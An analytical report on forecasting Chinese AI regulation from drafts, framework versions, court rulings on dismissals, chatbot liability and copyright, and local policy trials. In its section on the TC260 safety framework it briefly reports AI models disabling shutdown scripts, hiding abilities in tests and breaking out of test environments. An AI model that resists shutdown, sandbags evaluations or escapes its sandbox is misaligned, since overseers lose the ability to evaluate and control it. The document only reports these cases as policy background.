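The accompanying standard, GB 45438-2025, is mandatory, and the CAC can now reuse it. SESEC expected companies offering AI companions to follow it when telling users that they are talking to a machine. The CAC has already reused the algorithm registry, a government database in which companies file details of their systems. It created the registry for recommendation algorithms, and the rules on synthetic media, generative AI and companions all use it. Sheehan argued in July 2023 that such reusable tools would make each new regulation easier to write. A reader who inferred that the next major CAC rule on AI services would also require a filing would have been right, since the companion rules did so almost three years later.

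### The generative AI measures

The CAC's April 2023 draft measures on generative AI required both training data and a chatbot's output to be "true and accurate". On 10 July, Sheehan called this a potentially insurmountable hurdle because chatbots could not guarantee that their output was true. Three days later the CAC issued the final measures, which softened the requirement. Sheehan's paper now includes a note that the final text is "significantly less restrictive".

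Sheehan had picked out the clause most likely to cause trouble but did not predict what would happen to it, though he could reasonably have done so. If no company can meet a requirement and the government wants the industry to grow, either the requirement changes or officials stop enforcing it. The April clause was out of date after 93 days, as was any account that quoted it as settled Chinese law.

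### The rules on AI companions

The companion rules allow a closer comparison, because the draft's full text is public and lawyers have summarised the final version article by article. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) opened the draft to comment on 27 December 2025 with *国家互联网信息办公室关于《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见的通知* (2025), a notice that set out all 32 articles. Consultation closed on 25 January 2026, and the final rules came out 75 days later, on 10 April.

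In February, between the two versions, Carnegie Endowment (2026) identified scope as a critical open question. The draft covered AI products that imitate human personality and interact emotionally with users, which could have meant only companion apps or almost every chatbot. This reading was useful because the scope did change, although Carnegie did not say in which direction it would.

The table compares ten of the main provisions.

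| Provision | Draft, December 2025 | Final, April 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Emotional interaction with users | Only ongoing emotional interaction; customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and research excluded | Narrower |
| Safety assessment | Required at launch, and at 1 million registered or 100,000 monthly users | Same thresholds | Survived |
| Leaving a conversation | Provider must not obstruct the user | Same | Survived |
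| User threatens suicide or self-harm | A human takes over the conversation; provider contacts guardian or emergency contact | Provider intervenes and contacts guardian or emergency contact | Weaker |
| Two hours of continuous use | Prompt to pause | Reminder of time spent | Weaker |
| Training models on conversations | Separate consent for all user interaction data | Separate consent for sensitive personal information | Weaker |
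| Imitating an elderly user's relatives | Banned | Warnings and guidance for elderly users instead | Vanished |
| Minors | Guardian must consent to emotional companionship | No virtual partners or relatives for any minor; guardian must consent to other companion services for under-14s | Stricter for virtual relationships, looser for other services at ages 14 to 17 |
| Excessive flattery that breeds dependence | No separate ban | Banned | Stricter |
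| Fines | None of its own | 10,000 to 200,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $30,000) | Stricter |

Five of the ten provisions became narrower or weaker or disappeared, two stayed the same, two became stricter, and one became stricter in some respects and weaker in others. The entries for human takeover and for imitating relatives are based on Latham & Watkins' summary of the final duties, which mentions neither. Duan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* ("The regulation of human-like AI interaction and the limits of compliance"), also describe intervention and emergency contacts without mentioning a human operator.

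Drafts therefore tend to be stricter than final rules about what a product must do, at least in these two cases. The clauses that the CAC relaxed would have been expensive to follow, or would have covered products that had little to do with the original concern. Providing a human operator for every user in crisis, for example, would have required staff around the clock. The final rules kept almost all of the supervision measures, including assessments, filings, app store checks and annual reviews by provincial offices. Regulators also added penalties and protections for children, which few companies would oppose in public.

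The change of authorship may be part of the explanation. The CAC wrote the draft alone, but the National Development and Reform Commission, MIIT, the Ministry of Public Security and the market regulator also signed the final rules. The first two have industries to promote and may have pressed for the exclusions. This is a guess, because none of the five agencies has published its comments, but it fits Sheehan's account of how the CAC recruits other ministries to co-sign.

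A third set of rules, on the ethical review of AI, changed less on its most important point, the list of high-risk activities that need a second review by outside experts. Ministries published the draft on 22 August 2025 and issued the final version in the spring of 2026. Li had noted that regulators were preparing such a list, including algorithms able to mobilise public opinion and automated decisions with serious consequences for safety or health. Duan and colleagues found both on the final list, along with human-machine systems that strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health.

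#### What companies did

Comparing texts would not have revealed the largest immediate effect of the companion rules. ByteDance and Alibaba announced that their chatbots, Doubao and Qwen, would close their custom agents, which let users give a chatbot a role, a personality and a long memory, on 15 July, the day the rules took effect. Science and Technology Daily's *AI拟人化互动服务不得踩红线* (2026) ("Human-like AI services must not cross red lines") reported that ByteDance attributed Doubao's closure to a product adjustment. Sang Jitao, a professor at Beijing Jiaotong University, told the newspaper that persona and memory can create a lasting emotional relationship, which is what the rules regulate.

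Agents that help with work or study fall outside the final rules, and both experts interviewed for the paper said that the rules did not reject custom agents. ByteDance and Alibaba could have separated companions from assistants, but they withdrew the whole feature. If they did so because of the rules, anyone reassured by the new exclusions would have underestimated the rules' effect.

Smaller companies responded by checking users' identities. Zhong (2026), in *给“AI陪伴”划定安全边界* ("Drawing safety boundaries for AI companionship"), found that the companion apps EVE and MoMood asked adults for a name, an identity number and an emergency contact. Some platforms shut minors out between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. The article appeared in a state newspaper a few weeks after the rules took effect, so it shows how visible apps reacted but not whether the rules reduced dependence on the apps.

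### Drafts that never become final

All the examples so far ended in a final rule. Law firms write to clients about rules they will have to follow, and regulators seldom announce that they have lost interest in a draft.

There is a simple correction for short runs of successes, the rule of succession, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record:

estimated probability = (successes + 1) / (cases + 2)

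All five CAC drafts in the count were finalized, so Laplace's rule of succession gives a 6/7 (86%) chance that the next one will be. Adding the ethics rules raises this to 7/8, or about 88%. Either is a better starting estimate for the next draft than 100%, but both may be too high because the count leaves out dropped drafts.

The record for standards is worse. The zh-ai-community index omits even some successes, such as version 2.0 of TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework and the mandatory labelling standard. It also has no category for abandoned drafts, so the absence of dropped AI standards from it is weak evidence that none were dropped. A proper count would check what had happened, two years later, to every AI standard that TC260 opened for comment in, say, 2023 and 2024. Until someone does this, nobody can say how often TC260's drafts are adopted, and the labelling standard's success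 isn't enough to estimate the rate.

Individual clauses offer a partial substitute, since comparing the draft and final texts shows which clauses were kept and which were dropped. For example, a ban on imitating an elderly user's relatives was dropped after 104 days, although the draft that contained it became final on schedule.

### From the safety framework to binding rules

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024) is a voluntary document that lists the risks of AI and suggests ways to manage them. It covers dangers that no Chinese rule had addressed, including loss of control, in which an AI system escapes effective human oversight. It is harder to infer from the framework whether binding rules on these risks will follow.

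A new version of the AI Safety Governance Framework is almost no evidence that a binding rule is coming, because one is released every year. Xinhua's *China releases security governance framework concerning AI* (2024) reported the launch of version 1.0 during national cybersecurity week. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* reports that the second version came out during the same week in 2025, and Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) ("AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 released") reports that the third came out at the opening of the 2026 event. The CAC guides the work, and Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that the yearly updates help the CAC keep its influence over AI policy, a motive it would have whether or not a binding rule was on the way.

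The changes in wording are better evidence. The table's descriptions of the first two versions come from The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), and its description of the third comes from TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026).

| Version | Released | Treatment of loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 9 September 2024 | A future possibility: AI might acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control |
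| 2.0 | 15 September 2025 | Adds a sudden leap in intelligence as the trigger, and a principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control" |
| 3.0 | 14 September 2026 | Cites reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts, hid their abilities in tests and broke into outside systems; includes an appendix on managing the risks of agents |

Over two years the risk moved from speculation about the future to reported behaviour. In the preface to version 3.0, TC260 also wrote that AI shows signs of accelerating its own improvement, and that people should watch whether its speed and direction will exceed human foresight and control. The section on principles proposes laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control at all times.

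In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (October 2025) interpret version 2.0 as a roadmap for standards and a sign of growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models. This is a more modest claim than predicting binding rules. TC260's January 2026 draft practice guide loosely fits their interpretation, but it covers the use of AI applications, not the most capable models.

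The closest thing to a follow-up came on 8 May 2026, 20 months after version 1.0, when the CAC and other bodies issued guidelines on AI agents. Under the guidelines, developers are to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. The security risks listed include "operational loss of control". A Reuters report in The Straits Times treated the guidelines as evidence that China had begun turning its principles into more specific rules.

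That overstates how far China has gone. The guidelines are non-binding "implementation opinions". They address agents that misbehave while carrying out a task, a more immediate and narrower problem than a model that copies itself and seeks power. The rapid spread of agents in early 2026 would have given the CAC reason to act even if TC260 had never written about loss of control.

The ethics rules are closer to a binding duty. Reviewers must consider whether a system is controllable, and highly autonomous decision systems need an expert review when they are used where safety or health is at stake. But the rules can hardly be a result of the framework, because the ministries published their draft three weeks before version 2.0 of the framework and built it on a general 2023 scheme for reviewing the ethics of science.

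Searching for shared vocabulary would produce false matches. Article 3 of the draft companion rules requires regulators to prevent "abuse and loss of control", using the same Chinese word, *shikong*, that TC260 uses for AI escaping human oversight. In a rule about emotional dependence on chatbots, the word means something closer to a service getting out of hand. A program that counted the word would have wrongly recorded a draft of binding rules on loss of control three months after version 2.0.

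A forecast in September 2024 that China would have a binding rule on loss of control in frontier models within two years would have been wrong, as far as the published record shows. Neither the Reuters report nor the zh-ai-community index, which runs to October 2026 but has gaps, contains such a rule. A forecast of some official guidance on keeping AI agents under control would have been right.

The framework could still affect companies without a new rule. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, said in an interview republished as 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) ("AI safety governance upgraded again") that the framework is not mandatory but that regulators can use it as a yardstick when supervising companies. This would be hard for outsiders to see because companies' full safety assessments are not public. Version 3.0 might change what a provincial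 office asks about an AI agent's permissions long before any published rule mentioned them.

A reader might start with a 10% chance of a binding rule within a year, and think the stronger wording in version 3.0 is twice as likely if regulators are preparing such a rule than if they are not. The odds then double from 0.11 to 0.22, and the probability rises to 18%. The ratio of two is a judgement, and there is a good argument for a lower one, because TC260 had other reasons to strengthen its wording in 2026. AI agents in other countries had broken out of test environments, and Xi Jinping had said in July that AI must always remain under human control.

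A better signal would be a draft that required named companies, for example, to test a model before release for attempts to evade shutdown and to report the results to the CAC. The planned national AI law could contain such a requirement, but in August 2026 a foreign ministry official said only that China was speeding up its research into broader legislation.

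## Court rulings on dismissals, liability and copyright

Court rulings were a good guide to the later national position on liability, a poor one on dismissals and a misleading one on copyright. A ruling has no final version to compare it with clause by clause, as a draft rule does, so the nearest thing to a test is a later national text on the same question. In September 2026 the SPC issued 24 articles on AI disputes, including liability for harm and copyright, after lower courts had decided cases on both. In October the State Council's General Office issued guidelines on AI and employment, after a run of rulings on dismissals.

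### One legal test in two cities

The best-known dismissal cases depend on a clause in Article 40 of the Labour Contract Law. It lets an employer end a contract when a "major change in the objective circumstances" has made the contract impossible to perform and the two sides cannot agree on new terms. The employer must give 30 days' written notice or an extra month's pay. A company that uses the clause wrongly owes twice the ordinary severance, so disputes over whether AI counts as a "major change" are largely about how much a dismissal costs.

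A Beijing company dismissed a worker surnamed Liu, who collected map data by hand, after it switched to AI. A machine-written digest attached to Caixin's *Chinese Courts Rule Companies Cannot Fire Workers Simply to Replace Them* (2026) dates the hiring to 2009 and the dismissal to late 2024. The company defended the dismissal by calling the switch a major change, but the arbitration panel disagreed. As Stephen G. describes the panel's reasoning, a major change must be unforeseeable and external, like a natural disaster or a new government policy, but the company had chosen to adopt AI. The panel awarded Liu 791,815 yuan (about $114,000), and the city's labour bureau publicised the case on 26 December 2025.

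The Hangzhou worker, Zhou, joined a technology company in November 2022 as a quality assurance supervisor earning 25,000 yuan a month. Zhou matched users' queries with language models and filtered out illegal or private content, until models took over the work. The company offered Zhou a lower post at 15,000 yuan, a cut of 40%. When Zhou refused, the company ended the contract and offered 311,695 yuan, a little over a year's pay. Zhou asked for more and won at arbitration. The company sued in a district court in August 2025 and lost, then lost again on appeal. The Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court published the case on 28 April 2026.

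According to the Hangzhou government's account, the judges rejected every step of the company's argument. They held that a major change normally means an event such as a relocation or a merger, and found that the company had not shown the contract to be impossible to perform. They also held that a job with such a large pay cut was not a reasonable offer, so the company could not claim that it had seriously tried to agree on new terms.

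The two bodies reached the same result by different tests. A merger would count as a major change in Hangzhou but probably not under the Beijing panel's definition, because it is a company's own decision, like adopting AI. A company that merged with a rival and then gave the surplus work to AI might therefore win a dismissal dispute in Hangzhou but lose it in Beijing.

The Beijing case did not cause the initial Hangzhou result either, because Zhou's arbitrators ruled before August 2025, at least four months before Beijing's labour bureau publicised its case. A Beijing lawyer cited by Stephen G. expected the Beijing award to influence arbitration elsewhere, particularly in the north. The next two prominent cases came from Hangzhou and Guangzhou, neither of which is in the north.

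The Guangzhou case, published in June 2026, concerned a graphic designer surnamed Wei. Michigan Public's *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists* reports that the company had paid 41,000 yuan in severance, citing "major changes in objective circumstances", and that the court ordered it to pay 35,000 more. Judge Chen Shiyuan wrote that employers "cannot shift the risks associated with normal technological updates onto employees", much as the Beijing panel had argued. Anyone who forecast after the Hangzhou case that another court would rule the same way would have been right, because all three bodies were applying a clause that already existed.

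### From the headlines to the October guidelines

Many reporters drew a broader conclusion. Caixin's article described the Hangzhou decision as a significant precedent. Swezey (2026) wrote in *Chinese court rules firms can't lay off workers on AI grounds* that it built on a precedent set by another court in December, although that decision came from an arbitration panel. The Hangzhou court encouraged the broader reading. Swezey reports that it declared in a separate statement that companies cannot unilaterally lay off employees or cut their pay because of technological progress. Caixin is a Chinese outlet, so unfamiliarity with Chinese courts can't fully explain the headlines.

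The court's reasoning about Zhou was narrower, noting that the company had not cited downsizing or operating difficulties. This leaves open whether a struggling company could lawfully dismiss staff it replaced with AI. Article 41 of the Labour Contract Law allows mass layoffs in some circumstances if the employer consults the union or the whole workforce and reports to the labour authorities. Employers can also negotiate an employee's departure.

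In January, the labour ministry had promised a document that could help check the broader reading. If the leadership wanted to forbid companies to dismiss workers because of AI, this was the obvious place to do it. The General Office signed the document on 16 October and published it a week later as *关于适应人工智能技术发展助力构建就业友好型发展方式的意见* (2026) ("Opinions on Adapting to AI and Helping to Build an Employment-Friendly Model of Development").

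The full Chinese text has no rule on dismissal. The usual words for layoffs and for terminating a contract do not appear in it, and neither does the Labour Contract Law. Four of its 18 items come closest:

| Item | What the General Office wants | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | AI first in dangerous jobs and those short of workers; caution in labour-intensive industries; companies encouraged to explore an "unemployment buffer period" with advance notice and help in changing jobs | Any duty, minimum length or rate of pay |
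| 7 | An assessment of employment risk during the review of AI projects that need market access approval and could cost many jobs | A list of industries, or a threshold for "many" |
| 12 | Career advice, training, job referrals and prompt unemployment benefits for displaced workers who qualify | Any cost to the employer |
| 13 | Research on workers' rights alongside machines; enforcement of existing rights to pay, rest and safe conditions | Protection against losing the job |

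The Beijing News (2026), in *国务院部署应对AI替岗，劳动者转型能获得什么政策支持？* ("What support can workers expect as AI replaces jobs?"), warned readers not to treat the buffer period as a benefit they already had, and explained that introducing AI is not in itself a legal ground for dismissal. The principle behind the three cases therefore still applies, though the national guidelines did not strengthen it.

The buffer period counts in favor of Stephen G.'s forecast because it resembles the grace period that Liu Qingfeng had proposed, though it has no fixed length or obligation. In September, a month before the national text, Jiangsu province had listed a buffer period among its ideas to explore.

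#### What the rulings added

The ministry had already announced the document, so the rulings could only help to forecast its contents, and central documents were a better guide to those. In its AI Plus opinions of August 2025, the State Council asked for more training in AI skills, better assessment of the risks to employment, and support for innovation that creates jobs, according to Geopolitechs' *China will release policy document on responding to the impact of AI*. Item 7 repeats the last two almost word for word, 14 months later. The idea of assessing major projects for their effect on jobs dates back to a 2024 central document on employment.

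The Beijing arbitration panel wanted employers to consider changing the contract, retraining or an internal transfer before dismissing a worker, and Judge Chen in Guangzhou said much the same. Item 6 encourages similar support, but the training policies in AI Plus already did so before any of these cases became public. The rulings were about who pays when a particular company handles a dismissal badly, while the General Office was trying to slow job losses without slowing the adoption of AI.

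A reader of the May headlines might have given a 50% chance that the promised document would ban dismissals on AI grounds, for a Brier score of 0.25. A reader who gave 10%, reasoning that the State Council had just set a target of 90% adoption and was unlikely to make adoption expensive, would have scored 0.01.

### Layoffs that never become cases

Court rulings cover only disputes, and many workers who lose their jobs to AI never start one. The Beijing News describes a Ms Guo in Guangdong who translated and checked subtitles for short dramas sold abroad. At first she corrected the AI's output, but then the company gave the AI the whole job to save money. She negotiated a month to look for other work while still employed, so her departure would not appear in court statistics.

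Employers can also cut jobs without dismissing anyone. Bao Chunlei, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Labour and Social Security, told the newspaper that companies may freeze hiring or create fewer posts. The Labour Contract Law does not protect graduates who were never hired. Nearly one in six people aged 16 to 24 could not find work in June 2026, according to Michigan Public, though a slow economy would explain much of that even without AI.

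Stephen G. quotes a Zhihu user whose company hires hundreds of graduates it does not need each year, most of whom resign or are laid off within a year. This fits a 2023 study, which Stephen G. also cites, that found hiring rose when companies received government subsidies and fell back a year later. Neither example is about AI, but both show how employers can satisfy an employment policy without creating lasting jobs. The General Office now wants to encourage and subsidise more of this behaviour.

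Specialists disagree more about how Chinese labour law is enforced than about what it says. Guang Li, an employment lawyer at Taylor Wessing in Munich, told Michigan Public that the law is in some ways more protective than Germany's. Eli Friedman, a Cornell University scholar of Chinese labour, said that the state lacks the capacity to enforce it rigorously and has little interest in doing so. He also noted that Zhou, who won the case, is 35, an age at which many technology companies stop hiring people.

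In contrast to the dismissal cases, the online retailer JD.com says it has moved several thousand customer service staff into new or upgraded roles over two years, and that one of them now trains the AI that answers customers. JD.com chose the example and supplied the figure, so it is no more representative than the published court cases.

This evidence is anecdotal and doesn't show whether dismissals because of AI became rarer after April 2026. The October guidelines require a special survey of AI's effect on employment and continued tracking of the jobs it creates and replaces. These could supply the missing figures, but the government may not publish them, since it suspended publication of the youth unemployment rate in 2023.

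### Who is liable when a chatbot is wrong

In June 2025 a user surnamed Liang asked a general-purpose chatbot about applying to a university, and it gave false information about one of the university's campuses. When Liang objected, the chatbot repeated the claim and generated an offer of 100,000 yuan in compensation if the claim was wrong. Liang then pasted in the admissions information from the university's website, and the chatbot generated a reply acknowledging the error and suggesting a lawsuit in the Hangzhou Internet Court. Liang sued the company behind the chatbot for 9,999 yuan.

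The company replied that a model's output is not a promise, that it had taken proper care and was not at fault, and that Liang had suffered no real loss. The judges agreed that the output was not a promise. An AI system is not a person in civil law, so it cannot make a legally binding declaration, and its output did not count as the company's own declaration. They ruled that the company was not liable. News of the decision spread in January 2026 as the country's first case on AI "hallucination", the term for false statements that a model produces fluently.

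By contrast, another Chinese court held the provider liable when an AI system invented a criminal charge. Jiang's *技术不是“免责牌”，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任* (2026) ("Technology is no exemption card"), an article in the SPC's newspaper, presents the two cases together as background to the SPC's guidance. The SPC formed a drafting group in 2025. On 11 March 2026, MLex's *China's top court drafts AI guidance, signals case-by-case approach to disputes* (2026) reported that Li Jian, a senior SPC judge, had publicly confirmed the work. The SPC issued the guidance 180 days later, on 7 September, as *最高人民法院关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见* (2026) ("Opinions on Adjudicating Disputes Involving AI in Accordance with the Law").

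Zhao, in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes*, explains that the Supreme People's Court (SPC) issued a judicial policy document rather than a formal judicial interpretation. This choice affects how far lower courts will follow the document. It creates no new law, but it guides courts in applying existing laws and carries considerable practical authority.

Article 3 makes ordinary fault the default. Someone harmed through AI generally has to show that the developer, provider or user was at fault, unless a law specifically says otherwise. Judges are to weigh:

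- how and where the system was used, how autonomous it was, and how transparent;
- what the developer or provider did to prevent harm, and what was technically possible;
- how far the user could foresee and control the damage.

Article 7 applies this to chatbots. If generated content damages someone's reputation or privacy, the provider becomes liable if that person notifies it and it does not act promptly. The notice has to include some evidence and the person's real identity. The drafters modelled this notice rule on the "safe harbour" rule for internet platforms, which are generally not liable for a user's post until somebody complains about it. A user who deliberately prompts a system into producing harmful content is liable for the result.

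#### How much credit the rulings deserve

A forecast of a national fault rule based on Liang's case would have been correct, but it was easy to make. Article 1165 of the Civil Code already makes fault the general rule for civil wrongs, and an SPC policy document cannot override the code. The second ruling was also less of a contradiction than it looked, because under a fault rule one provider can be liable and another not, depending on what each did.

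It was unclear whether courts would treat a chatbot as a product, which matters because a manufacturer can be liable for a defective product without being at fault. According to Sun Haoliang's *规则转译* ("Translating the rules", 2026), the SPC applies product liability to physical products that contain AI, such as self-driving cars, because they can injure people directly. It applies the fault rule to generative AI, which mostly outputs information. Sun, a vice-president of Northwest University of Political Science and Law, regards the SPC document as a whole as an adaptation of existing law to new settings, not a separate regime for AI.

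The SPC had economic as well as legal motives. The People's Daily (2026) reported that the court wanted to avoid imposing heavy liability on companies while the industry is young. The same balance shaped the CAC's final rules on chatbots, and a forecaster could have predicted it from Beijing's general enthusiasm for the industry without reading any cases.

The 24 articles alone, however, wrongly suggest that a provider is not liable until someone complains. According to Jiang, members of the SPC's adjudication committee insisted that companies must not take the profits without the responsibility. They said that courts could still apply Article 1197 of the Civil Code, under which a provider that knew or should have known of an obvious violation is liable even if nobody complained. The drafters put this in a separate commentary instead of the articles.

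The drafters looked at lower-court cases, which helps to explain why those cases were a better guide here than on dismissals. Jiang reports that the drafting group worked through the questions about AI that judges most often submit to an internal advice service, studied the AI cases in the SPC's reference database, and consulted local courts, companies, scholars and ministries. The SPC is responsible for making courts decide similar cases alike, so it has to deal with conflicting rulings itself. The General Office has no such duty, and its October text mentions no court decision.

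### Copyright in AI images and training data

The copyright ruling that foreign lawyers know best came from the Beijing Internet Court in 2023. On 24 February that year, a man surnamed Li used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make a portrait of a young woman that looked like a photograph. He chose the model, wrote prompts for what the picture should and should not contain, and set the parameters. Two days later he posted it on the social network Xiaohongshu. Li sued after someone surnamed Liu cropped out his watermark and used the picture to illustrate an article.

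The court later set out its reasoning in *涉人工智能典型案例* (2025) ("Typical Cases Involving AI"). It found that the picture was an "intellectual achievement" because Li had put in effort between conceiving it and selecting the final version. It also found the picture original, because it differed recognisably from earlier works and Li's choices and adjustments reflected his taste. The judges had seen in court that changing a few prompts or parameters produced a different picture. Li had to be the author, because Chinese copyright law recognises only people and organisations as authors. Liu had to apologise and pay compensation.

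Readers understandably took this as China's position. National Law Review's *Early Jurisprudence from Beijing on the Intersection of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists, as the first lesson of the court's cases, that AI-generated works can be protected and that the author is the person entering the prompts. The article notes that cases from this court may carry limited weight unless the SPC has also selected them, though they may count for more than most because the court sits in the capital.

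Forecasters should have given the ruling less weight because neither side appealed, so no higher court reviewed its reasoning, and because courts elsewhere did not all agree. The SPC's drafters wrote in their commentary that users often claim copyright in AI output and that courts have taken different views.

On 7 September the SPC declined to decide whether AI output can have copyright or how to treat the use of works to train models without permission. It had reason to decide, since the national five-year plan that began in 2026 calls for rules on who owns AI-generated output, and there is a similar call in a State Council plan for intellectual property. Meng (2026) reported in *最高法发布重要《意见》：对这两个问题暂不作规定* ("No rule for now on these two questions") that Li Jian told reporters opinions on both questions had diverged widely during drafting.

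*最高法明确涉AI知产纠纷案件审理规则* ("Top court clarifies rules for AI intellectual property disputes"; An Ranran, 2026) summarises the commentary's account of the disagreement. For AI output, the difficulty is whether it meets the legal definition of a work, which must be an original human creation in a definite form. The drafters also noted that no country had yet legislated on this.

One camp wanted courts to treat training as fair use or as non-infringing. They argued that training resembles human learning, does not interfere with the normal use of a work, and would be prohibitively expensive if developers had to ask millions of scattered authors for permission. The other camp replied that models sometimes reproduce the works they were trained on or generate competing ones. They thought that commercial and non-commercial training should be treated differently, and that the existing list of fair uses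 covers neither.

A forecast in late 2023 that national guidance would adopt the Beijing court's view would therefore have been wrong for at least the next three years. It may still come true before the five-year plan ends in 2030. A forecast that the SPC would avoid AI copyright altogether would have been wrong too. The court decided several nearby questions:

- A company cannot escape liability for infringing output on the ground that a machine produced it.
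- A developer that denies infringement has to explain where its training data came from and how it trained the model.
- A user who knew of an earlier work, or should have, infringes by generating something substantially similar.
- Training on personal information that is already lawfully public is generally allowed within reasonable limits, unless the person has objected or the effect on them is serious.

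The second of these could matter as much as a ruling on training itself, though a reader waiting for the SPC to declare training legal or illegal could easily miss it. Authors usually can't find out what is in a model's training data, and a developer that has to disclose it in court may prefer to settle.

### How courts choose the cases they publish

Typical cases signal policy and help make other courts' rulings consistent. Courts group them to convey a message and often time their publication to a particular date. Zhou's case appeared just before May Day in a set on the rights of AI companies and workers. The Beijing Internet Court presented its eight AI cases of September 2025 as a contribution to the "healthy and orderly development" of the industry.

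This limits what a reader can infer from several published cases that agree. If workers won 60 of 100 disputes over AI dismissals in a year, and the courts published three of those wins before May Day, the public record would be three wins out of three. The record would be the same if workers won only 20 and the courts again published three wins. It therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1 and doesn't help a reader tell the two situations apart. The gap between published and decided cases is large in practice. Zhao reports that Chinese courts concluded 908 cases on data ownership and transactions in 2025.

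The choice of cases is also evidence of what the selecting body wants people to believe, so it matters a great deal who chose them. The SPC had already chosen two of the Beijing Internet Court's eight cases as typical cases of its own, and those two fared differently from the other six. The table compares the five lessons that National Law Review drew from the eight cases with the SPC's later opinions.

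| Lesson from the Beijing Internet Court's cases | Already an SPC typical case? | SPC opinions, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A synthetic voice that the public can recognise is covered by the speaker's rights | Yes | Adopted in article 4 |
| Making a virtual image of a person without consent violates that person's rights | Yes | Adopted in article 4 |
| The person who writes the prompts can own copyright in AI output | No | Left open |
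| A platform that removes posts as AI-generated has to give a reasonable explanation | No | Not among the topics in the SPC's summary |
| A virtual character can be a work of art protected by copyright | No | Not among the topics in the SPC's summary |

The voice rule in article 4 names the same three features that the Beijing judges considered when they asked whether people could recognise a speaker: timbre, intonation and pronunciation style. The SPC published its set of endorsed cases 362 days before the opinions, so anyone who had read the set would have had almost a year's notice of both rules.

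Five lessons are too few to establish a pattern, and the two successes partly reflect the SPC agreeing with itself. Still, the comparison is a reason not to judge a case by its fame. The Beijing Internet Court lists three honours for its AI image ruling, including a place among the top ten rule-of-law events of 2023, but none of them is selection by the SPC as a typical case.

The SPC's next view on copyright will probably appear in its reference cases and its answers on the judges' advice service. Its drafters told the adjudication committee that they would use both to guide lower courts on the open questions, then write a rule once they had more experience. Since the SPC chooses which cases enter its reference database, the first AI image case admitted there would be stronger evidence of a coming national rule than another few typical cases from Beijing.

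## Local AI regulations as forerunners of national rules

Chinese cities and provinces often try out a rule because Beijing wants to see how it works, whereas courts rule only on the disputes brought to them. A local regulation might therefore be a better guide to national policy than a court case. So far, local AI regulations have a modest record of predicting national rules. Shenzhen and Shanghai passed regulations on the AI industry in 2022, but much of what they share with today's national rules was already national policy when the cities adopted it.

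### How a policy experiment works

The political scientist Sebastian Heilmann calls China's practice of testing policies locally "experimentation under hierarchy". Local officials look for solutions, but the central leadership decides which solutions spread. Wang and Yang (2021) describe the usual course of a trial in *Policy Experimentation in China*. A ministry publishes guidelines and either assigns sites or asks for volunteers. Each site then issues its own action plan. If the ministry likes the results, it adds further waves of sites, presents some sites as models, and finally issues a national policy. If it doesn't, it usually stops adding sites without announcing that the trial has failed.

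Carbon trading trials began in 2011 in five cities and two provinces, and the policy went national in 2021. Fourteen provinces tried catastrophe insurance for farmers in two waves from 2017, but the policy never reached the rest of the country. A trial that has quietly ended can look for years as if it is still running, so a forecaster may keep expecting a national rule long after officials have lost interest.

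### How often local policies go national

Wang and Yang searched a legal database at Peking University for documents that mention trial sites or trial zones. They found 19,812 documents and grouped them into 633 experiments that central ministries and commissions started between 1980 and 2020. The average experiment lasted 2.25 years, and 53.9% became national policy.

The rate depends on how committed Beijing was at the start. When the ministry had published a timetable for national adoption in advance, 62.0% of trials went national, compared with 36.2% of the others. (These two figures imply an overall rate of about 44%, probably because they count trials still in progress as not adopted.)

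In 80.7% of the experiments, the trial sites were richer on average than places that did not take part, although the planning commission's guidance asks for representative sites. Wang and Yang attribute nearly half of this bias to politics, including local leaders' hopes of promotion and their ties to ministers. Local governments also spent almost 5% more in the relevant area during a trial, and this extra spending ended when the policy went national. Beijing does not fully correct for these advantages. Trials were more likely to go national if they took place in richer places or in places that happened to receive a windfall from land sales.

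*Fixed Effects as Generated Regressors* (2026) explains the choice of sites more favourably, noting that Beijing often sets the goal and leaves the details to the localities, so strong local governments may work out methods that weaker ones can use later. Either way, a forecaster should give more weight to a trial in a rich city with a capable government.

The 53.9% is too high a starting point for most local policies, because Wang and Yang could count only experiments that Beijing had already endorsed. *Laboratories of Autocracy* (Luo, Wang and Yang, 2025) covers the rest. The researchers took policy names from cities' annual work reports and searched 3.7 million documents for each name's first appearance. Of 115,679 policies that cities carried out between 2004 and 2020, 94,685 had begun locally. Beijing adopted 25.68% of these or turned them into central trials, on average 5.73 years after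 they began. Nearly a third never spread beyond the place where they began.

A forecaster's starting probability for a new local rule therefore depends on whether Beijing has asked for it. Neither study matches AI regulations exactly, because local people's congresses pass those as legislation. Luo and colleagues studied only executive-branch documents, and Wang and Yang mostly studied ministry-run trials.

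#### Directions from the centre, tools from the cities

For *Decoding China's Industrial Policies*, Fang, Li and Lu (2025) had several language models read 3 million government documents from 2000 to 2022. The models identified about 770,000 as industrial policies and extracted each policy's target industries and its tools, such as subsidies, tax breaks or support for research. Cities tended to follow higher levels of government in choosing which industries to support. New tools, however, started in richer regions and later appeared elsewhere and in the policies of higher-level governments. A local AI document should thus be more useful for forecasting how Beijing will pursue a goal than for forecasting the goal itself.

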